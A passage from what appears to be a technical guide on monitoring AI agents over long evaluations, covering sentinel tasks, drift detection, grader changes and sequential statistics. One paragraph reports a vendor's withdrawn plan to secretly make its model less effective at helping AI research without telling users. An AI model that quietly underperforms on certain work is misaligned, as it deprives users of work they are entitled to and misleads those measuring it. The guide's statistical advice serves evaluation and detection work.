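Vendors also replace models on purpose for certain requests. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns that when a request to Codex, the company's coding agent, resembles hacking, OpenAI may reroute it to the less capable GPT-5.2. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, reports that the model field in the response logs shows the switch. Users can also cause a switch, because Codex sometimes offers to retry a slow request with what OpenAI calls a faster but less intelligent model. Accidental switches are harder to document. In the forum post *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, a ChatGPT subscriber writes that OpenAI acknowledged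 a fault that had moved about 3 percent of some paid users' turns to a smaller model.

For a short time, recording the returned model name would not have been enough to detect every change. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to make the model less effective at helping to develop frontier language models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (Fortune, 2026). The methods, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, included rewriting the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activity, but Fable 5 would still have answered. Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours, and its revised system card describes switching to an Opus model instead. The original safeguard would probably never have affected a support agent, but it could have lowered the score of an agent doing AI research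 without leaving a trace in the evaluation records.

Dated copies of vendors' status pages are worth saving. On October 27, 2026, for example, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) reported a possible problem with one model across three of its interfaces, without giving a cause. But a status page that lists no problems is weak evidence that nothing changed, as the weeks before Anthropic's 2025 investigation show.

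### Sentinel tasks

A team can check for unannounced changes by regularly giving the agent the same set of tasks with known answers, called *sentinel tasks*. If the score falls, either something about the agent has changed or the drop is due to chance.

The tasks used to detect changes need careful selection. A program should check the answers, because a model grader may also change. The tools should work on a saved copy of the data, since live websites change. Tasks that the agent always fails can't reveal a decline, and public benchmarks contain surprisingly many of them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken.

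The tasks also have to go through the same platform and account as real requests, at similar times of day. Some should imitate the awkward features of real sessions. The March 26 bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a suite that ran every task straight through would never have triggered it. Some fixed prompts should also go to the model without the scaffold. If the agent's score falls but the model's answers to these prompts look the same as before, the scaffold is the more likely cause.

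Chance makes small drops hard to see. If an agent succeeds at 80 percent of tasks and the team compares two runs of 200 tasks, with different tasks in each run, the 95 percent margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.078

or about 8 points either way. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 80 to 75 percent, each run would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

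tasks. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent threshold for false positives and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection.

Using the same tasks in both runs reduces the number of tasks needed to detect a change. Agents tend to pass easy tasks both times and fail hard ones both times, so only tasks whose result differs between runs add noise to the comparison. If their share is d and there are n tasks, the margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(d/n). Two independent sets of results with 80 percent success rates would differ on 32 percent of tasks. If an unchanged agent's results differ on only 16 percent, the margin with 200 tasks shrinks from 8 points to 5.5, and detecting a 5-point drop takes about 500 tasks a side instead of 1,090. The team could also run 170 tasks three times each, which is nearly as good for detecting a change but covers a narrower range of work.

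Each team has to measure the disagreement on its own tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent sessions on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is meant to make the model's choices as predictable as possible. A standard deviation of 1.5 points there would be about 2.4 points on a suite of 200 similar tasks. The 16 percent in the example corresponds to 2 points, so it is slightly optimistic.

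### Adding up small drops

Comparing each run with the one before wastes information. Four slightly bad runs in a row may be convincing together even if none is alarming alone. Factories have long handled this with a running-sum chart, which statisticians call a CUSUM. After each run, the team updates the sum by the rule

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + baseline − score − allowance)

and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. The allowance stops ordinary fluctuations from piling up. It is usually half the size of the drop that the team most wants to catch.

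With a baseline of 80 percent, an allowance of 1 point and a threshold of 10, four runs at 77, 75, 77 and 75 percent bring the sum to 2, 6, 8 and 12, so the fourth run triggers the alarm. A simpler rule that triggers only when a single run falls more than three standard deviations below the baseline, here below 74 percent, would not have raised an alarm by then.

The threshold sets the trade-off between detection speed and false alarms. The figures below are averages for a suite with a standard deviation of 2 points.

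| Alarm rule | Runs between false alarms | Runs to detect a 2-point drop | Runs to detect a 5-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run below 74% | 740 | 44 | 3.2 |
| Running sum above 10 | 930 | 10 | 3.1 |
| Running sum above 8 | 340 | 8 | 2.6 |

The running sum detects a small drop about four times as fast as the simple rule, but it has little advantage for a large one. Lowering the threshold from 10 to 8 means detecting a drop a run or two sooner, but with daily runs over twelve weeks it raises the chance of a false alarm from about 8 percent to 20 percent.

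All of this depends on an accurate baseline. A baseline averaged from ten runs can easily be 0.6 points too high, and the higher threshold would then give a false alarm about every 100 runs instead of every 930. The run-in period is a good time to collect more runs. A vendor's published score is no substitute for them. In its notes on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that comparison figures for its older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those it published earlier.

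Cost is the main obstacle to running all 200 sentinel tasks every day. Over twelve weeks, they would add 16,800 sessions to the 1,200 real ones the support agent handles. Running the suite once a week cuts that to 2,400, but a 5-point drop would then take about three weeks to detect. For the same money, the team can run a seventh of the tasks each day and compare each task with its own past record. Daily scores would be much noisier, but with the threshold adjusted for that, the chart would detect a 5-point drop in about 11 days on average, with the same 8 percent chance of a false alarm over the run.

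The suite will still miss short faults. If the instruction that Anthropic withdrew in April 2026 had lowered a support agent's score by 3 points, detecting the drop would have taken about six runs of the full daily suite, but the instruction was in place for only four days. No affordable suite would have detected misrouting that affected 0.8 percent of requests. User complaints, which alerted Anthropic in both episodes, remain a useful second source of evidence.

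After an alarm, the team should immediately rerun the suite to rule out bad luck, and check whether the fingerprint has changed. If the drop persists and the fingerprint is the same, the team should treat the drop as an unannounced version change and start a new period. The chart suggests that the change began just after the last run at which the sum was zero. Dating the change this way prevents chance failures among real users from determining where a period ends.

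### Testing whether the model is still the same

Sentinel tasks reveal changes in how well the agent works. A test that needs fewer resources checks only whether the model still gives the same answers in the same proportions. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a standard two-sample testing problem.

At the start of the run, the team sends the model a few dozen short prompts, perhaps ten times each, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary, and stores the answers. Later it does the same again. It then scores how similar any two answers to the same prompt are, for example by the share of positions at which they have the same character, and calculates

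D = (average similarity among old answers) + (average similarity among new answers) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new)

If the model hasn't changed, old answers resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and D is close to zero. If the three averages are 0.40, 0.42 and 0.35, D is 0.12. To test whether chance could explain that, the team pools the old and new answers, splits them at random and recalculates D, repeating this 1,000 times. If ten of the 1,000 random splits give a D of 0.12 or more, the p-value is about 0.01.

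Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had deliberately altered, for example by storing the weights less precisely to save memory. The test detected the typical alteration 77 percent of the time, using an average of ten answers per prompt. They then tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that didn't match the weights Meta had released. Users of an open model can make that comparison because they can run the original themselves. With a closed model, a team can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, so it would miss a fault present from the first day.

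A positive result is best used as a reason to run the full sentinel suite immediately. It doesn't show that the agent has become worse, because new hardware may alter the wording of answers without affecting any refunds. A team that treated every detectable difference as a new version might end up with more periods than it can analyse. The team also has to allow for repeated testing, because twelve weekly tests at the 5 percent threshold have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A threshold of 0.4 percent per test lowers that chance to about 5 percent.

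Moëll and colleagues suggest hosting an open model oneself, so that no vendor can change it. This is the surest way to keep a model fixed for months, but the best open models trail the best closed ones, and the team has to deal with its own serving faults. Renting the same open model from a third party offers much less protection, since many services failed Gao and colleagues' test.

### Planning around retirement dates

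Vendors eventually retire snapshots, so before choosing a model, the team should add up all the time it may need. Evaluating the support agent might take two weeks of run-in, 12 weeks of measurement and four weeks for a side-by-side run, or 18 weeks in all. A restart near the end would add another 12. A snapshot that the vendor plans to retire in four months is therefore a poor choice even without a restart.

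A model with no announced retirement date when a twelve-week run begins could still be retired before the run ends. Anthropic's published policy, for example, has been to give at least 60 days' notice, which is less than nine weeks. Preview models are riskier because vendors usually promise less notice for them.

Nobody can test a model once it is gone, so the team should run the whole sentinel suite several times on both the old model and its replacement while both are available, and keep the full transcripts. Those runs can't show how real customers would have fared with the other model, but they may be the only direct comparison of the two models anyone can make.

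## Telling a changed agent from a changed grader or workload

Sentinel tasks can show whether the agent has changed. Scores from real sessions are harder to interpret. If the average falls, the agent may have got worse, users' requests may have become harder, or the *grader* (the person or model that scores the sessions) may have become stricter.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, tried to separate these causes for Zara, an agent that holds live job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Between late March and late August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches, roughly one a fortnight. They rated nine aspects of each interview, such as conversation structure and latency, and the study's main index is the average of these ratings. They also flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session or audio badly out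 of sync with the video. The firm updated the agent on April 12, July 16 and July 29.

### How a new reviewer hid an improvement

Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch, alone until May 21. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each batch, and a third reviewer scored 47 recordings in a single batch. Zhang and Esposito treat each score as a sum:

y = θₜ + γᵣ + ε

Here θₜ is how well the agent performs in batch t, γᵣ is the severity of reviewer r (negative for a strict one), and ε is noise, including whatever made that interview easy or hard. Within a batch, θₜ is the same for both reviewers, so the gap between their averages estimates the difference in severity. A's scores then link the batches. The method assumes that the firm assigned recordings without regard to difficulty and that each reviewer's standards stayed the same.

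B scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than A did. In the August 10 batch, B scored 112 of 260 recordings, or 43 percent, which lowered the batch average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34. The adjusted index had risen by 0.48 since May 9, but the raw average had risen by only 0.13. Over the whole study, the raw trend was flat, while the adjusted index rose by 0.53. A's scores alone rose slightly faster than the adjusted index, so the improvement doesn't depend on the adjustment.

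One correction per reviewer wouldn't have been enough, because the gap between A and B depended on what they were scoring. B scored 1.40 standard deviations lower than A on latency, where reviewers decide how long a pause is too long, but agreed with A about whether the video froze. B was more lenient on critical failures, flagging 2.0 percent of recordings compared with A's 5.0 percent. The gap on the main index varied between batches from 0.53 to 0.90, more than chance would easily explain, so the adjusted figures are more reliable for the trend than for any one batch.

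If both reviewers had become more lenient, the result would look just like an improving agent. The firm could have tested this by mixing unmarked March recordings into the August batches. Support tickets offer a partial check, because no reviewer influenced them. From May to September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10 percent a month relative to tickets about technical issues. The number of interview tickets stayed roughly flat while the number of interviews about doubled. These data support the view that the agent improved, but they don't show by how much, and they start too late to check the spring.

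### Updates, a placebo date and an unexplained jump

Zhang and Esposito compared the two batches before each update with the two after it. Around April 12, the index rose by 0.20 standard deviations and conversation structure by 0.37, but critical failures also rose, by 4.7 percentage points. A team that watched only the index would have called the update a success. The update replaced the voice model and rewrote the speech component, which may have introduced a new fault. Lost recordings could also explain the rise in failures. When a candidate reconnected, a second recording could overwrite the first, and reviewers may have blamed the agent for the missing part.

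The vendor launched a new model on April 23. Zara ran on models with fixed version names, so the launch should have changed nothing. Zhang and Esposito used it as a placebo date to see whether their method would find an effect anyway. The index moved by only 0.02, but critical failures appeared to rise by 4.0 points. The comparison shares two batches with the one for April 12, so the placebo is a weak test and the apparent rise doesn't discredit the method.

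Each comparison also rests on only four batches. The p-value for the rise in the index around April 12 is 0.008 if every recording is treated as independent, but 0.29 if the calculation accounts for similarity between recordings in the same batch. Zhang and Esposito therefore present the sizes of these changes as rough estimates.

The largest jump, 0.34 standard deviations, came between May 21 and June 1, seven weeks after the most recent update. Someone may have changed a setting outside the code repository, the vendor may have changed the model without changing its name, or the candidates may have been different. Fingerprints of each session's configuration could have confirmed or largely ruled out the first explanation.

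The study can't show that evaluating Zara made it better. Every part of the service was evaluated, so it had no unevaluated part to compare against, and code changes were no more common in the week after reviewers finished a batch than chance would predict.

### How long a result stays useful

If an agent changes between logged updates, its last evaluation goes out of date even when the team does nothing. Zhang and Esposito estimated that the index moved by 0.086 standard deviations in a typical week for reasons the change log doesn't explain. If the weekly movements are independent, their variances add up, and the uncertainty about the agent after s weeks is

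√(P + q × s)

where P is the variance left after the last batch and q is the weekly variance, 0.086² = 0.0074. The uncertainty reaches a chosen size D after

s = (D² − P) / q

weeks. For D, Zhang and Esposito took the rise of 0.20 around the April update, the largest they observed. Their forecasts imply that P is about 0.003, which gives (0.04 − 0.003) / 0.0074 = 5 weeks. After that, the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as its biggest update had taken place. Fourteen batches give only a loose estimate of q, so the range runs from 1 to 21 weeks.

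The formula assumes that the agent drifts a little every week, but Zara's index moved in a few steps. When Zhang and Esposito treated the late-May jump as a separate event, as they had the three updates, their estimate of the remaining weekly movement fell to zero. A result for such an agent can stay accurate for months and then suddenly become wrong. The frequency of such changes is very hard to estimate from a single unexplained jump. If jumps arrive at random at a constant rate, observing one in 19 weeks is compatible with an average of anything from one every three or four weeks to less than one a decade.

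The five-week figure is therefore best used as a rough guide to when this firm should have scored another batch. Another team would have to estimate its own interval, which should be longer if its agent has dated model snapshots and complete configuration records, since fewer changes would go unexplained.

### When the grader is a model

Many teams use a language model, called a judge, to score their agent's sessions. As Zhang and Esposito point out, each version of a judge is a separate rater, so changing versions is like replacing one reviewer with another. The new judge may also differ from the old one in more than severity. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals.

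| Judge update | Effect on the scores | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | About a third of a standard deviation more lenient | Convert the old scores to the new scale |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Stricter on weak proposals, more lenient on strong ones | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | The same score for 93 percent of proposals | Don't use the new judge |

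The new Mistral judge still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so a team that only read a few justifications would have missed the failure. For Qwen, conversion could correct the average, but it removed less than 8 percent of the variation in how individual scores had shifted.

Newer judges aren't reliably stricter or better. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, while the new Qwen was more lenient than the old one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared four sizes of one judge model and four releases of another. According to Zhang and Yang, only the step from the smallest size to the next clearly improved accuracy.

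Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls on a small set of items, some known to be good and some known to be flawed. The team first checks whether the judge can still tell good items from flawed ones, then whether the ranking changes more than it does when one version scores the items twice, and then whether the average score has changed. By this test, GPT-5.5 needed calibration, but the 48 proposals in the test understated the problem. GPT-5.5 and the GPT version it was compared with gave different pass-or-fail results for 12.5 percent of those proposals and 33 percent of a larger set. Calibration reduced the 33 percent only to 19 percent.

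A team that has saved its sessions can avoid conversion by rescoring them all with the new judge. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, paid $0.00156 per call to a strong judge for texts of about 600 tokens. At that rate, rescoring the support agent's 1,200 sessions would cost about $94 if each transcript were 50 times as long as those texts. The team should also score the later sessions with the old judge while it is still available, to check whether the choice of judge affects the conclusion.

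Vendors can also change a judge without notice. Li has the current judge keep rescoring a fixed set of human-scored items, called anchors. The agent can't affect these items, so if the judge's scores for them move by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five new items, Li's method detected a swap from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 new items, it detected the swap in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

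Too few anchors can also lead a team to blame the agent for a change in the grader. Li simulated a judge that suddenly became harsher while the system it was scoring stayed the same. With the smaller set of anchors, the method wrongly attributed the drop in scores to the system in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset, because the alarm for falling quality went off long before the anchors showed that the judge had changed.

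Li's method is slow for a service with few users. On the first dataset, the Gemini swap typically took about 500 items to detect, which would be five weeks for the support agent. A service that small should rescore the whole anchor set every week, and immediately whenever the agent's score drops.

### Overlapping the graders

Human graders need similar checks. Zhang and Esposito recommend that at least one reviewer score part of every batch, and that two reviewers both score a fraction of it. When two reviewers score the same session, its difficulty doesn't affect the comparison between them, however the team assigned the sessions.

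Having two people grade the same sessions also gives a more precise comparison than having them grade different ones. Suppose both grade the same 20 of the support agent's 100 sessions each week, or 240 sessions over twelve weeks. If they disagree on 10 percent of them, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between the success rates they record is about 4 percentage points. If they had graded 240 different sessions each, with success rates around 80 percent, the margin would be about 7 points.

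School testing has long used both overlap and rescoring. NAEP, the US national school assessment, has a second person score 5 percent of responses in large state samples and 25 percent in smaller national ones. It also has current scorers rescore responses from an earlier assessment and compares the new scores with the old. For questions worth two or three points, NCES, the agency responsible for NAEP, wants the rate of agreement between new and old scores to be within 8 percent of the rate at which the earlier scorers agreed with each other.

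How often today's graders agree with the old scores doesn't show whether a change in grading has shifted the success rate. If they disagree on 8 percent of sessions and are always stricter, the success rate drops by 8 points, but if half the disagreements go each way, it doesn't change. The team should also record the average difference between the new and old scores. The graders shouldn't know which sessions are old or which agent version produced them.

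### When the mix of work changes

Suppose a support agent resolves 60 percent of refund requests and 90 percent of questions about orders. If refunds grow from 20 to 40 percent of its work, its overall success rate falls from 84 to 78 percent, even though its success rate on each kind of request hasn't changed. To correct for this, the team averages the success rates for each kind of request using the original mix, which gives 84 percent both before and after the shift. As with groups of users, the team has to fix the categories before the run, and it should sort sessions by what the user first asked.

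Statisticians call this standardising the mix. It doesn't help with differences within a category, such as refund requests becoming more complicated, and it can't handle a kind of request that didn't appear in earlier sessions.

The recordings of Zara don't identify the job or the candidate, so Zhang and Esposito couldn't standardise. According to the firm's job records, software roles rose from 17 to 27 percent of interviews between March and May. Critical failures rose from 2.8 to 6.3 percent over the same period. The growth in software roles could explain only part of that rise, assuming that the reviewed recordings had the same mix of jobs as the firm's interviews as a whole. If every critical failure in March had happened in a software interview, the failure rate in those interviews would have been about 16.5 percent. At that rate, raising their share to 27 percent would bring the overall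 rate to only 4.4 percent.

The share of applicants who came through referrals also fell, from 79 percent for jobs posted in April to 44 percent for jobs posted in August. The decline began in June, too late to explain the jump in late May, but it may have contributed to the later improvement.

A separate experiment can keep the workload fixed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had them all spend eight hours making the same program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because everyone worked on the same task, a change in workload can't explain the difference, but the result may not carry over to other tasks.

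### Re-estimating old results after changing the test

Sometimes evaluators have to change the tasks themselves, usually because the old ones have become too easy for agents. METR measures agents by their *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that it predicts they will complete half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. METR also replaced Vivaria, the software that ran the agents, with Inspect. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before.

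Without that step, the change of test would have looked like progress. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes on the old test, and the newer GPT-5 has one of 214 minutes on the new test, which is 2.3 times as long. The ratio is 1.5 when both models take the old test and 1.8 when both take the new one.

METR also ran three models with every combination of tasks and software, which separates the two changes. The figures are time horizons in minutes.

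| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, the new tasks raised the estimate with either software. Changing the software lowered the estimate on the old tasks but barely affected it on the new ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate hardly changed, so a correction based on that model would have been wrong for the other two. The intervals are wide, and o3's last one runs from 73 to 201 minutes. But when METR compared scores task by task on the old suite, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them.

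The new test also shortened the estimated doubling time of the time horizon for models released since 2023, from 165 days to 131. Estimates for older models mostly fell and those for recent ones rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and accepts a small change in what it measures to get a better suite.

METR couldn't re-estimate every model, partly because vendors had withdrawn some of them. For the oldest, it carried the previous figures over into the new trend. The analysis needs version numbers too, because in March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its estimates (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). By May, METR warned on the same page that the suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR released another update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI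 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

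## Looking at results before the run is over

Once a team can trust its agent's scores, it will want to act on them before the run ends. If a support agent is clearly outperforming the human staff after four weeks of a twelve-week run, the company could give it to every customer eight weeks sooner. But the usual statistical tests assume that the team analyses the data once, on a date it chose in advance. A team that tests every week and stops at the first significant result will find false differences much more often than it intends.

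### Why repeated looks mislead

If the agent and the staff are equally good, one test at the usual 5 percent threshold still has a 5 percent chance of finding a difference, and each further test raises the overall chance of a false positive. The University of Washington lecture notes *Interim Monitoring* (2023) put the false-positive rate at 8.3 percent with two equally spaced looks at the data, 14.2 percent with five and 24.8 percent with twenty. Five independent tests would give a rate of 22.6 percent. The rate for five looks is lower because each look reuses all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree.

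A team that keeps checking its results will eventually get a false positive. In *Design-Based Confidence Sequences*, Ham, Lindon and colleagues (2022) simulated an analyst who ran a test at the 10 percent level after every new observation. By the 500th observation, the false-positive rate had reached 70 percent.

### Boundaries for a planned number of looks

Clinical researchers usually solve this problem by requiring stronger evidence at each look. They measure the evidence with a *z-score*, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation. A single test at the 5 percent level needs a z-score of at least 1.96 in either direction. *Group-sequential boundaries* are higher thresholds, one for each look, that keep the false-positive rate for the whole run at 5 percent.

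Two sets of boundaries are standard. Stuart Pocock proposed the same threshold at every look, which for five looks is 2.41. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts very high and falls almost to the ordinary one. The table applies both sets to a comparison between a support agent and human staff. The agent and the staff as a group each handle 100 randomly assigned sessions a week for twelve weeks, and each succeeds about 80 percent of the time. Every session comes from a different customer.

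| Sessions per group | Pocock's threshold | Lead needed | O'Brien and Fleming's threshold | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 2.41 | 8.8 points | 4.56 | 16.7 points |
| 480 | 2.41 | 6.2 points | 3.23 | 8.3 points |
| 720 | 2.41 | 5.1 points | 2.63 | 5.6 points |
| 960 | 2.41 | 4.4 points | 2.28 | 4.2 points |
| 1,200 | 2.41 | 3.9 points | 2.04 | 3.3 points |

In this example, O'Brien and Fleming's rule requires the agent to be 40 successes ahead of the staff, whichever look it is. That is a huge lead after 240 sessions but a modest one after 1,200. Pocock's rule requires a lead of 21 successes at the first look and 47 at the last.

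A single test at the end would need a lead of 3.2 points, so O'Brien and Fleming's four extra looks barely raise the lead required at the end. According to course notes from the University of Athens, the O'Brien-Fleming boundaries need less than 3 percent more data than a single test for the same chance of detecting a real effect. Pocock's boundaries stop a run sooner when the difference is large, but they need about 21 percent more data, and Pocock himself recommends against them.

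A cruder rule needs no special software. The team stops early only if the one-sided p-value is below 0.001, and subtracts 0.001 from the final threshold for each interim look. With four interim looks and a final one, the final threshold drops from 0.025 to 0.021. This works for any test and any timing, but the threshold rises so abruptly at the last look, from 0.001 to 0.021, that an agent could miss it at the fourth look, lose some of its lead and still pass at the fifth.

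### Spending the error allowance

The boundaries in the table assume five equally spaced looks. A live evaluation rarely keeps to such a schedule, because traffic varies and meetings move. Lan and DeMets (1983) solved this with a *spending function*, which specifies how much of the allowed false-positive rate the team may have used up by each stage of the run. The most popular one imitates O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries:

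allowance spent = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.241 / √t)]

Here t is the fraction of the planned sessions that the team has collected, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At the end of the run, t is 1 and the formula gives 2.5 percent, the allowance for wrongly declaring the agent better. The team keeps an equal allowance for wrongly declaring it worse.

Suppose the team first looks after 348 of the 1,200 sessions per group, so t is 0.29. At that point it can spend a false-positive probability of only 0.003 percent, which makes the threshold 4.00. If it looks again after 660 sessions, t is 0.55 and the total it can have spent rises to 0.25 percent. Software such as the University of Wisconsin's *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* then calculates the threshold that spends exactly the difference, allowing for the overlap with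 the first look. That threshold is 2.81, and the threshold for the final analysis is 1.97.

The team doesn't need to decide the number or dates of the looks in advance, but the results mustn't influence either. If the agent narrowly misses the threshold on Monday and the team looks again on Wednesday for that reason, the calculation no longer holds. It is safest for someone who hasn't seen the results to choose the dates.

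The team also has to fix the planned total in advance, because t is a fraction of it. This is awkward when the end of the evaluation is uncertain. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a study of how models read financial charts, notes that evaluators who pay per query routinely stop early because the budget runs out, the provider withdraws the model or the interim results seem clear.

### Intervals that stay valid at every moment

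A *confidence sequence* removes the need for a schedule. It is a series of intervals, updated after every session, with at least a 95 percent chance that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary 95 percent interval has that chance only at one sample size chosen beforehand. With a confidence sequence, the team can look whenever it likes, stop for any reason or continue past the planned end. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, derived a family of such sequences. One of them is easy to calculate. After n sessions, the interval extends on either side of the estimate by

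√[(V + ρ) × ln((V + ρ) / (ρ × α²))] / n

where α is the error allowance, usually 0.05, V measures the variation in the data so far, and ρ is a constant that the team fixes before the run.

Ham and colleagues show how to use this formula for a randomised comparison. In the support example, half of all sessions go to the agent. Before each session, the team predicts the success rate, here 0.8. The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent session scores 2 × (outcome − 0.8), and a staff session scores −2 × (outcome − 0.8). The average score estimates the agent's lead over the staff, and V is the sum of the squared scores. A success adds 0.16 to V and a failure adds 2.56, so at an 80 percent success rate V grows by about 0.64 per session. A poor prediction doesn't bias the result, but it makes V larger and the interval wider.

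The constant ρ determines the sample size at which the sequence is most efficient. It should be about an eighth of the value V will have at the sample size the team cares about most. With ρ = 100, the sequence is most efficient after about 1,300 sessions, and the margins are as follows.

| Sessions in both groups | Ordinary 95% margin, valid for one look | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | 7.2 points | 11.4 points |
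| 1,440 | 4.1 points | 6.4 points |
| 2,400 | 3.2 points | 5.0 points |

Being able to look at any time makes the interval about 1.55 times as wide, so the team would need about two and a half times as many sessions to reach the ordinary margin of 3.2 points. Ham and colleagues' version is also an approximation that becomes accurate as data accumulate, so the team shouldn't act on the first few dozen sessions. If the team randomly assigns whole customers instead of single sessions, it has to treat each customer as one unit, because the formula relies on the random assignment.

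For the success rate of a single version, with no control group, the same formula works with V = n/4. Howard and colleagues prove that the formula is valid at every sample size when used this way. With ρ = 12, the margin after 400 sessions is 7.6 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for an ordinary interval at an 80 percent success rate. The margin is wider partly because the formula assumes the largest possible variance.

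A confidence sequence remains valid even if the run never ends, which a twelve-week evaluation doesn't need. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) develops intervals that allow continuous looking only between a chosen start and a chosen end. Its continuous version of O'Brien and Fleming's rule would let the support team look at any moment between 240 and 1,200 sessions per group. The team would need a final lead of about 3.7 points, compared with 3.3 for five looks and 5.0 for the confidence sequence.

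### What a version change does to each method

Group-sequential boundaries rely on the agent's true lead staying the same throughout the run. Suppose version A leads the staff by 8 percentage points over 480 sessions per group. It is then 38 successes ahead, just short of the O'Brien-Fleming boundary of 40. Version B replaces it and is no better than the staff. To cross the boundary, B only has to be two successes ahead on its own sessions at one of the three remaining looks, which will happen by chance more than half the time. The team would then announce that its agent beats the staff, although the version its customers now use doesn't.

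If neither version differed from the staff, the team would still cross the boundary only 5 percent of the time. But crossing it no longer supports a conclusion about any particular version, so a team that uses these boundaries should freeze the agent for the whole run. If a change is unavoidable, the team can start new boundaries for the new version or redesign the rest of the run using the conditional error principle, which limits the remaining chance of a false positive to what the original plan allowed.

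Confidence sequences work better because they don't require a constant effect. Those of Howard and colleagues and of Ham and colleagues estimate the average effect so far, however the effect changes over time. Their intervals remain correct after a version change, but the average may differ substantially from the current effect. Ham and colleagues give the example of push notifications whose effect on a customer shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of time, so the average effect so far is always about twice the current effect.

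An abrupt change can be worse. Suppose version A leads the staff by 12 points for 800 sessions per group, and version B then trails by 4 points for 400. The average lead over the run is 6.7 points, with a confidence sequence from about 2 to 12. The team can correctly conclude that the agent has been better than the staff on average, even though the version customers are now using is probably worse than the staff.

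When the effect is constant, the team can keep the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit seen so far, because all the intervals are supposed to contain the same number. After a version change, the average moves, so the earlier limits no longer apply.

Bayesian methods don't avoid the problem either. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which applies them to evaluations of language models, argues that Bayesian conclusions remain valid whatever rule ended the data collection. But it warns that model drift during the evaluation may undermine the decision to stop.

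### Starting a second sequence

The remedy is to start a second confidence sequence on the date of the change, using only sessions that begin after the change. This sequence describes the current version, and the original still describes the average over the whole run.

The two sequences have to share the error allowance. If each has its own 5 percent, the chance that at least one is wrong at some point can reach 10 percent. With 2.5 percent each, the total stays within 5 percent and both intervals become about 8 percent wider. A sequence with a tenth of the allowance, 0.5 percent, is only 24 percent wider than one with all of it. A team can therefore save part of its allowance for changes it doesn't yet expect without widening its intervals much. It has to set that part aside in the protocol, because it can't take back allowance that the first sequence has already used.

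If the team doesn't know how many changes there will be, it can split the second half of the allowance with the rule Lonkar used for candidate edits. The first new version would get about 1.5 percent, the next about 0.4 percent, and later versions progressively less.

In the example, version B's interval after 400 sessions per group would run from about −13 to 5 points. This is too wide to show that B is worse than the staff, but the company would also have no good evidence that B is better. If B really trails by 4 points, the company would need about 2,150 sessions per group, or 21 weeks, to show it.

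The starting date must not come from the results. If the team starts the sequence where the failures seem to begin, it will have selected a bad stretch. The date of a logged update is suitable even if poor results prompted the update, because the new sequence uses only later sessions. A date from the sentinel tasks is also suitable, because those tasks are separate from real sessions.

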